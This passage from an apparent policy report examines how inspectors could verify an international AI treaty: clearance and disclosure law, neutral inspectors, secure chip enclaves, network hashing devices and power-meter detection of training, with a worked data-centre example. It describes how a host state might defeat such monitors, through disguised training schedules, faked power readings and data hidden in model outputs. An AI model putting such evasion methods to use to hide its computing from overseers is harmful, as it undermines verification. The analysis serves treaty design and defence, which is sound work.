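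The Energy Secretary can waive the ban but must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that the visit serves national security, according to the text on CustomsMobile. That is too slow for a challenge inspection with 12 or 24 hours' notice. PolicyRisk lists exemptions for IAEA inspectors and for people on treaty-based nonproliferation exchanges. Inspectors under an AI treaty might not fit either category, so Congress would probably have to add them if the treaty covered computers at these laboratories.

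### How allies share secrets

Allies mostly avoid clearing each other's citizens. They decide what they are willing to share with the other government, then rely on it to vet its own people.

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out the American procedure:

1. An authorised official decides that sharing the information would clearly benefit the United States and would be consistent with its foreign policy.
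2. The other government agrees to protect the information about as well as the United States does, and not to pass it to a third country.
3. That government confirms in writing that each recipient has the right clearance. The directive calls this a security assurance.
4. If the information leaks, the other government must promptly tell Washington.

General security agreements usually settle these conditions in advance. They set out how each country will safeguard the other's secrets, according to a chapter on the FAS website. Security experts from each government may also visit the other country to review its precautions.

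The same disclosure rules apply to exchange officers, who work inside an ally's armed forces. Similarly, if an American company employs a citizen of another NATO country on a NATO contract, that country's government confirms the person's NATO clearance to DCSA. In war, American commanders may disclose information up to Top Secret to an allied force fighting alongside them.

Nuclear weapon data falls under a separate regime and has its own category, Restricted Data. The U.S. Code requires a separate investigation of a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", though officials may accept one that another agency has already done. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* forbids exchanging this data with other countries unless a specific exception applies.

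Congress created one of these exceptions in July 1958, the same month the United States and Britain signed their nuclear agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the President may authorise an exchange of weapon data with a country that contributes substantially to mutual defence and has already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain had tested its own bombs, so American data could improve its weapons without creating a new nuclear power.

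These arrangements suggest that close allies could inspect each other's classified AI work without much new law. They are a poor model for rivals, because a government's security assurance is of little use if that government might itself misuse the secrets. Beijing might protect American secrets as carefully as Washington does, but the Chinese government would still have them, and it is the government Washington most wants to keep them from.

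### Secrets disclosed without a clearance

The American and Soviet inspectors who visited each other's missile bases had no security clearance from their hosts. Each government had decided what the other could learn, and the treaties set out how inspectors would learn it. Washington could admit a Soviet officer it assumed worked for Soviet intelligence, as long as it was willing to let Moscow know everything he saw.

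American law also lets IAEA inspectors see some classified information at civilian nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these plants, can issue a written disclosure authorisation for an inspector. The NRC's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* then requires the operator to show the inspector any classified information relevant to the visit, except Restricted Data. The operator may also give the inspector copies of documents if the authorisation allows it, and must keep a record of each copy for five years.

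The authorisation confirms that the inspector represents the IAEA and may visit under an agreement with the United States. The rule does not mention a background investigation. In other cases, operators may release classified material only to people with proper access authorisation, according to FindLaw's *Access to matter classified as National Security Information and Restricted Data*.

Congress is more cautious about places where inspectors might see weapon designs. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025) bars the IAEA from inspecting a nuclear weapons laboratory or production plant until the Energy Secretary certifies that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data.

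But a 1994 amendment allows the United States to give another country even Restricted Data when necessary for "the verification of a treaty". Unlike the 1958 exception, it does not require the other country to be an ally or to have made progress on its own weapons. The President must find that sharing the data would promote both countries' security without creating an unreasonable risk, and the two countries need a formal cooperation agreement. The United States could therefore, in principle, share selected weapon data with Russia or China to verify a treaty.

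The amendment doesn't cover AI, but Congress could use it as a model. A law could let the President tell a treaty partner, for example, how many AI chips are at a classified site, while keeping training methods secret. The inspectors would not need to be American or prove their loyalty to the United States. China would need an equivalent authority, because it would also be hosting American inspectors.

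### Four ways to staff an inspection

| Arrangement | Who could be bribed or pressed | Who would trust the finding | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host clears a rival's inspectors | The inspectors, by either government | Perhaps neither side | In principle, anything |
| Allies recognise each other's clearances | The inspectors, by outsiders or by either ally | The allies | Code, training records and military uses |
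| Citizens of a third country serve | The inspectors and their governments, by both rivals | Both rivals, if they accept the choice | Whatever both rivals agree to show |
| Inspectors stay uncleared and a device withholds the secrets | Anyone who builds, installs or maintains the device | Both rivals, if both can test the device | Questions agreed in advance |

Clearance by the host government would allow inspectors the deepest access, but their own government would have good reason to forbid it. The host would learn about an inspector's debts, foreign contacts and travel, which is much of what an intelligence service needs to recruit her. If an American inspector persuaded Beijing that she was loyal to China, Washington would be reluctant to rely on her report. The host could also keep inspectors out by never finishing the background investigation, as states could once keep IAEA inspectors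 out by not replying when the agency proposed them.

The 1995 order offers a partial way round this by letting American agencies investigate people in the United States at a foreign government's request, if those people consent. China could ask the FBI to check an American inspector before she travelled, but China would have little reason to believe the answer, since the FBI works for the government sending her.

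Recognising each other's clearances is much more practical for allies. A British inspector with a British clearance could examine an American military AI system if Washington approved the disclosure. This could help the two governments agree on safety rules for such systems and give their inspectors experience. But China would be unlikely to accept a British finding that the United States was obeying a treaty, just as Iraq didn't accept that a team of Americans and Britons was neutral.

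Both rivals would have to accept any inspectors from third countries, who may seem the fairest choice, and this could quickly shrink the pool. If an inspectorate proposed 200 specialists and each rival independently rejected half, only about 50 would be acceptable to both. Many of the most capable specialists would probably have worked for, or studied in, one of the two countries, giving the other a reason to object.

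Both American and Chinese intelligence services would also target a neutral inspector. Her government might depend on American chips or Chinese trade, so either country could press it to influence her. Her neutrality wouldn't reduce the damage from a leak either, because a Swiss engineer who learned an American training method could sell it to China as easily as a Chinese engineer could pass it to her own government.

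Third-country inspectors may therefore be more useful for judging evidence than for exploring classified programmes. Daley suggests that a cleared or jointly trusted panel assess the most sensitive tests of a monitoring system. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. He acknowledges that this fails if the parties don't trust the panel to protect their information.

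The fourth arrangement, like the information barrier for plutonium, protects secrets without relying on an inspector's discretion. In a version Scher and Thiergart describe for testing an AI model, the owner's model and the inspectors' test run inside a protected part of a chip, which allows only code both sides have approved. Neither side sees the other's sensitive data, and inspectors get the agreed result. Some Nvidia chips already have this feature, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

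They also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and could, for example, compare the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it can destroy the chip. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

If inspections rely on devices, an intelligence service would try to bribe the devices' engineers rather than inspectors. A corrupt engineer might compromise every device of the same design, while a corrupt inspector can falsify only the results of her own visits. Both sides would therefore need to examine the design and randomly choose which finished devices to take apart.

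Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, and expect verification there to remain limited even then. For an agreement between rivals, keeping inspectors away from the secrets still looks like the best of the four arrangements. Neither government would have to trust the other's citizens, and the engineering problems seem more likely to be solved than the conflict of loyalties.

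### What an engineer can carry in memory

The files of a trained AI model are much too large to memorise. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 200 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. But a training method, such as which data to use at which stage or how to change a formula, may take only a few sentences to describe, so an inspector can memorise it before she leaves.

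If a laboratory finds a change that cuts the computing needed for a given result by 20%, an inspector who remembers it and passes it on could save a competitor about $100 million on a $500 million training run. She might also learn which expensive approaches had failed, which would save the competitor from trying them.

An engineer who remembers how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are slow to produce, whereas an AI engineer's next employer may already have all the chips it needs to use what the engineer remembers. The first laboratory might never discover the leak, and if it did, the competitor could say its own staff had the same idea.

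The IAEA reduced the risk of inspections spreading knowledge of bomb design by sending people who already knew how to build a bomb. This would work less well for AI, because an engineer from a leading laboratory knows that laboratory's methods but not its competitors' latest ones. She would be among the people best qualified to inspect a competitor, but also among those best able to use what she saw.

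An inspectorate could pay former inspectors to stay out of the industry for a time. If it had 100 inspectors who each served seven years, about 14 would leave each year. Paying each of them $500,000 a year for two years would cost roughly $14 million annually, which is small next to the $500 million training run in the example. It would still be hard to stop them from informally advising former colleagues. The payments also would not stop an officer on loan from a rival government from briefing that country's laboratories as part of her job.

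A few inspectors who see part of a method may add little risk for commercial laboratories, whose own engineers can already leave for competitors and take their knowledge with them. Inspectors would add more risk for military and intelligence programmes, because few of their employees go on to work for a rival state.

### How much inspectors can check without learning secrets

These difficulties matter less if inspectors can do most of their work by counting chips and measuring electricity. A technician could do much of this, and she would be less able than an AI researcher to use any secrets she saw.

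Scher and Thiergart describe an especially promising check that needs physical access but no access to code. Inspectors would limit how much data could flow in and out of a group of chips, perhaps 128 of them. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data. But it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run, because the groups would have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters.

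If each group had to send a two-byte correction for every parameter of the model with 100 billion parameters, it would send 200 gigabytes at each step of training. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, one step would take almost four and a half hours, and 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. The same connection could carry about 3 million words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each. A cheat could compress the corrections and send them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin.

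Measurements of power use are weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find it difficult to tell from them what chips were doing if a capable state was trying to disguise the work. Temporary access to the code might make this feasible, because inspectors could then record how much power each known type of work used. But this would require someone to see the code, or both sides to trust a machine to examine it.

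At a classified site, even the number of chips may be secret, because it indicates how much computing power an intelligence agency has. A government can disclose that number without disclosing what the chips are for. The United States and Russia similarly told each other how many warheads were on each missile at an inspected base. A rival would learn something useful from the number of chips, but it could gain more from learning a method it could copy.

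Inspectors could check a treaty's limit on how many chips a country had, or on how it connected them, by counting alone. To check a ban on a particular training method, or a requirement that a military model refuse certain orders, they would need to test the model or examine how its owner had trained it. Both governments would have to decide in advance which results the inspectors could see.

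## The treaty rules applied to one AI data centre: a worked example

Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server. A cloud company rents 8,000 of them to commercial customers, and the armed forces use the other 2,000 for classified work in a separate hall. The country has joined an imaginary treaty that requires it to declare its chips and every training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations. An international inspectorate fitted seals and meters at the site six months ago. Ten of its inspectors now return to confirm that the site still has 10,000 chips and that no undeclared run has taken place since.

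If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the whole site could finish a run of that size in about 12 days, and the classified hall alone in about 58 days. The treaty's rules on people and equipment mostly follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Who may come

Each team needs three specialists in firmware, the basic software built into chips and servers. They check whether anyone has altered it to make a chip misreport its identity or its work. The inspectorate employs 12 such specialists. The treaty bars four of them because they are citizens of the inspected state, and that state refuses another three because they are citizens of its main rival, which leaves five who can serve on the team.

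Five people can form ten teams of three, compared with 220 for the original 12. If one of the five is ill and another is busy, only one team is left, and one more objection stops the inspection.

Each refusal raises the chance that the inspectorate can't form a team by more than the one before. Suppose a team needs three specialists, and each specialist is independently unavailable a fifth of the time. With eight acceptable specialists, the inspectorate would be unable to form a team about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 6% with five specialists, 18% with four and 49% with three.

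The table tests four remedies against the same numbers.

| Rule | Accepted specialists | Left if two are unavailable | Further objections needed to stop the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cap of three objections | 5 | 3 | None allowed |
| START I's grounds: indictment, conviction or expulsion | 8 | 6 | 4, each on one of these grounds |
| No objections after notice | 5 | 3 | 1, made before notice |
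| Three more specialists from third countries | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The cap on refusals has to apply to each speciality. If the host could refuse 10% of an inspectorate of 200, it could reject 20 people, including all eight firmware specialists allowed to inspect the host. Even a cap of three refusals for firmware specialists wouldn't help if the host used all three and one of the remaining five fell ill.

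START I's narrow grounds for refusing inspectors would help the inspectorate much more, but the host would have to let its rival's engineers near classified computers without the assurance, which START I gave, that it could send its own inspectors in return. As a compromise, the narrow grounds could apply only to the commercial hall, where eight specialists could then work, and the host could refuse anyone entry to the classified hall.

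A ban on objections after notice would protect a team once the inspectorate had named it, but it would not enlarge the pool of inspectors, so a host could still prevent the visit by objecting to one specialist early enough.

Hiring more specialists would help only if they came from third countries, because the host would reject any from its rival. Hiring three would add as many acceptable specialists as limiting the host's objections to the grounds in START I, and would cost $1.5 million a year at $500,000 each. For this site, hiring them and banning late objections looks like the best combination, because the host keeps its veto over its rival's citizens. It would be hard, though, to find three good firmware engineers whom neither rival had trained or employed.

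### Escorts at the keyboard

The inspectors would go round in pairs with escorts, who would open the racks and make sure that staff had switched off screens in the classified hall. Five pairs would need at least five escorts who understand the equipment, because an escort without that knowledge could not tell a reasonable request from an intrusive one.

Chemical inspectors may not operate a plant, and the same rule here would bar AI inspectors from operating the data centre's computers. This protects the host from malicious software and accidental shutdowns, but inspectors then see only what the host's computers display. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that software the operator controls could fake a chip's power and temperature readings, or replay old ones while a hidden job runs. Inspectors therefore need to take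 some measurements of their own.

### Equipment that neither side has to trust

A host need not worry about an instrument attacking its network if the instrument never connects to that network. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one such instrument, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

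Such a probe could still collect too much information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals of this kind. Their probe took 10 million readings a second, but the software did almost as well when they cut the rate 256-fold. The host could insist on the slower rate, but would have to find out for itself how much the slower readings revealed.

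Some checks do need a device on the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one that would sit on every data cable between the site and the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of the data passing through.
2. It replaces spare fields in each packet of data, where someone could hide a message, with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
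3. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the inspectors along an optical fibre.
4. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of the light, so it can check that only hashes are leaving.
5. Inspectors later pick some hashes, and the host must produce the matching data in a secure facility.

If the host had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting. The host doesn't have to trust the inspectors' electronics, because it can see everything they send.

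Nobody has yet tested the design in practice, and an operator could still smuggle data out by hiding it in the small random variations of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case. At that rate per chip, the 10,000 chips here could send 2 megabits a second, enough to carry out a 200-gigabyte model in just over nine days. The armed forces might also not need to send a model out if they could use it inside the hall.

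The host might instead insist on supplying the equipment for the classified hall. Inspectors could test its power meter by switching on a load of known size, much as New START inspectors tested the host's satellite receivers at known positions. As with the plutonium detector, a hidden switch could defeat such tests, and examining the meter's chips might not reveal it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture. Inspectors could guard against this better by putting their own simple meter on the same cable outside the hall and comparing the two meters' totals.

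### Racks, readings, logs and staff

Access is where secrecy and verification conflict most. The tasks below run roughly from the least to the most revealing.

| Task | What inspectors would learn | Could it work in the classified hall? |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and check seals | How many chips there are and whether anyone has moved them | Yes |
| Read a power meter for the hall | When the hall is busy and whether its power follows the rhythm of training | Yes, especially if the meter reports only alarms |
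| Compare a chip's current with declared work | Whether the chip ran something undeclared | Only if inspectors watch the comparison recordings being made |
| Check logs and re-run some jobs | Code and data, unless a machine both sides trust handles them | Not yet |
| Read code or examine model weights | Training methods and what the model can do | Only if the host decides to disclose them |
| Judge what a run was for | Military plans | Probably not |

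*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. At a minute per chip, ten inspectors would need about 17 hours to count every chip. They could save time by checking every seal and opening 100 of the 1,250 servers at random. If the host had swapped chips in 25 servers without disturbing the seals, the inspectors would have about an 88% chance of opening at least one of them. Between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding joint monitoring of the doors to the inspectors' own cameras. For the classified hall, the host might allow cameras only at the door.

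About once a second, chips training a large model pause their calculations to exchange results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter taking at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tested varied the work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a day, the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

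Those results come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. At this site each hall would need its own meter, because the company may be training a declared model in another hall. Readings from the classified hall would reveal when the armed forces were busy, so the host would probably want that meter to release only an alarm, not the readings themselves.

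**Adding up the energy.** Inspectors could also ask whether the site used more electricity than its declared work required. The difficulty is that the energy needed for a calculation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend what it saves on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on the hidden calculations that the energy allows:

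[(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *D* + *S*] / *h*

*D* is the number of declared calculations, *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the least and most energy each one might need, *S* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *h* is the least energy a hidden calculation might need. If declared calculations each needed between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy and hidden ones needed 1.0, an operator could hide 30 calculations for every 100 it declared, even with no uncertainty about overheads.

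One study found that, on Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule designed to deceive hid at least 41%. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' settings, the amount they could not rule out fell to 5.9%.

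Power readings would be much more useful if inspectors could also re-run declared work. In six months the imaginary site could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the A100 figures carried over, an operator could hide 41% of that from inspectors who had only power readings, which is more than six times the treaty's threshold. With re-runs as well, the operator could hide 5.9%, or 9.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is just below the threshold.

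**Comparing each chip with its declaration.** In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software only on the current that one H200 drew while idle or doing declared inference. The software then detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson alternated training with inference to hide it, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

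That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could instead put probes on 50 chips chosen at random. A hidden run using 1,000 chips would take 116 days, and there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of those chips would have a probe. False alarms would fall to about six an hour, and inspectors could choose to investigate only when several probes raised the alarm together. They would also need to fit identical sealed boxes to the other chips, so that the operator couldn't tell which chips had probes and keep the hidden run away from them.

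The comparison recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He concludes that inspectors must witness the recordings. Inspectors would also need to spread the recordings over several days, because software that relied on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. In the classified hall, inspectors would have to be confident that the work they were watching was not training. That might require the host to show them the code, so this seemingly unobtrusive check could depend on one of the most intrusive.

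**Logs.** The site has about 44 million chip-hours in six months, and a run at the threshold needs about 2.8 million, or 6%. To rule out such a run, the host has to account for at least 94% of its chip-hours. The classified hall has 20% of them, so even perfect commercial records would not be enough if the armed forces accounted for none of that hall's use.

Scher and Thiergart would check logs by re-running some declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure, but these have not yet been built. Until they are, the host would have to choose between showing inspectors classified code and leaving those hours unexplained.

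**Staff.** Baker and colleagues think interviews could begin with little preparation, though their value depends on how well people can lie. An escort would be present, as in chemical plant inspections. An engineer in the classified hall could say whether any job had used more than 500 chips for a month without revealing what the job did. Inspectors would learn more from narrow questions about facts like this, agreed beforehand, than from general questions she had to refuse.

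**Code, weights and purpose.** Physical measurements cannot show why someone ran a job. Kimpson's software reacted in the same way to real training and to a test run that discarded everything it learned. Inspectors would need to test the model or see its data to distinguish a translation system from one that selects targets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in a post about verification generally that a scheme suited to low-sensitivity data may be impractical for state secrets.

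*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers two partial answers. Sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If the available checks gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. An army that depended on those chips would be very reluctant to agree to a shutdown.

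### What the team takes home

Inspectors would leave with the chip count, the seal numbers, photographs taken by the escort, the hashes and a list of alarms. The detailed recordings of electrical current, about 35 gigabytes a day for each chip with Kimpson's equipment, should stay at the site in a container that both sides have sealed, because better software might later extract secrets from them.

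The report could give upper limits instead of describing classified work. Suppose probes in the classified hall raised alarms for 40 days in spring, and the host says only that the job was secret and permitted. Even if all 2,000 chips had been training throughout, they could have done at most 6.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. If the inspectors had also checked that no cable linked the two halls, they could report that the job had stayed below the threshold without knowing what it was.

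If the alarms had lasted 60 days, the limit would be 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold. The inspectors would then have to report that they could not rule out a violation, unless the host told them more about the job.
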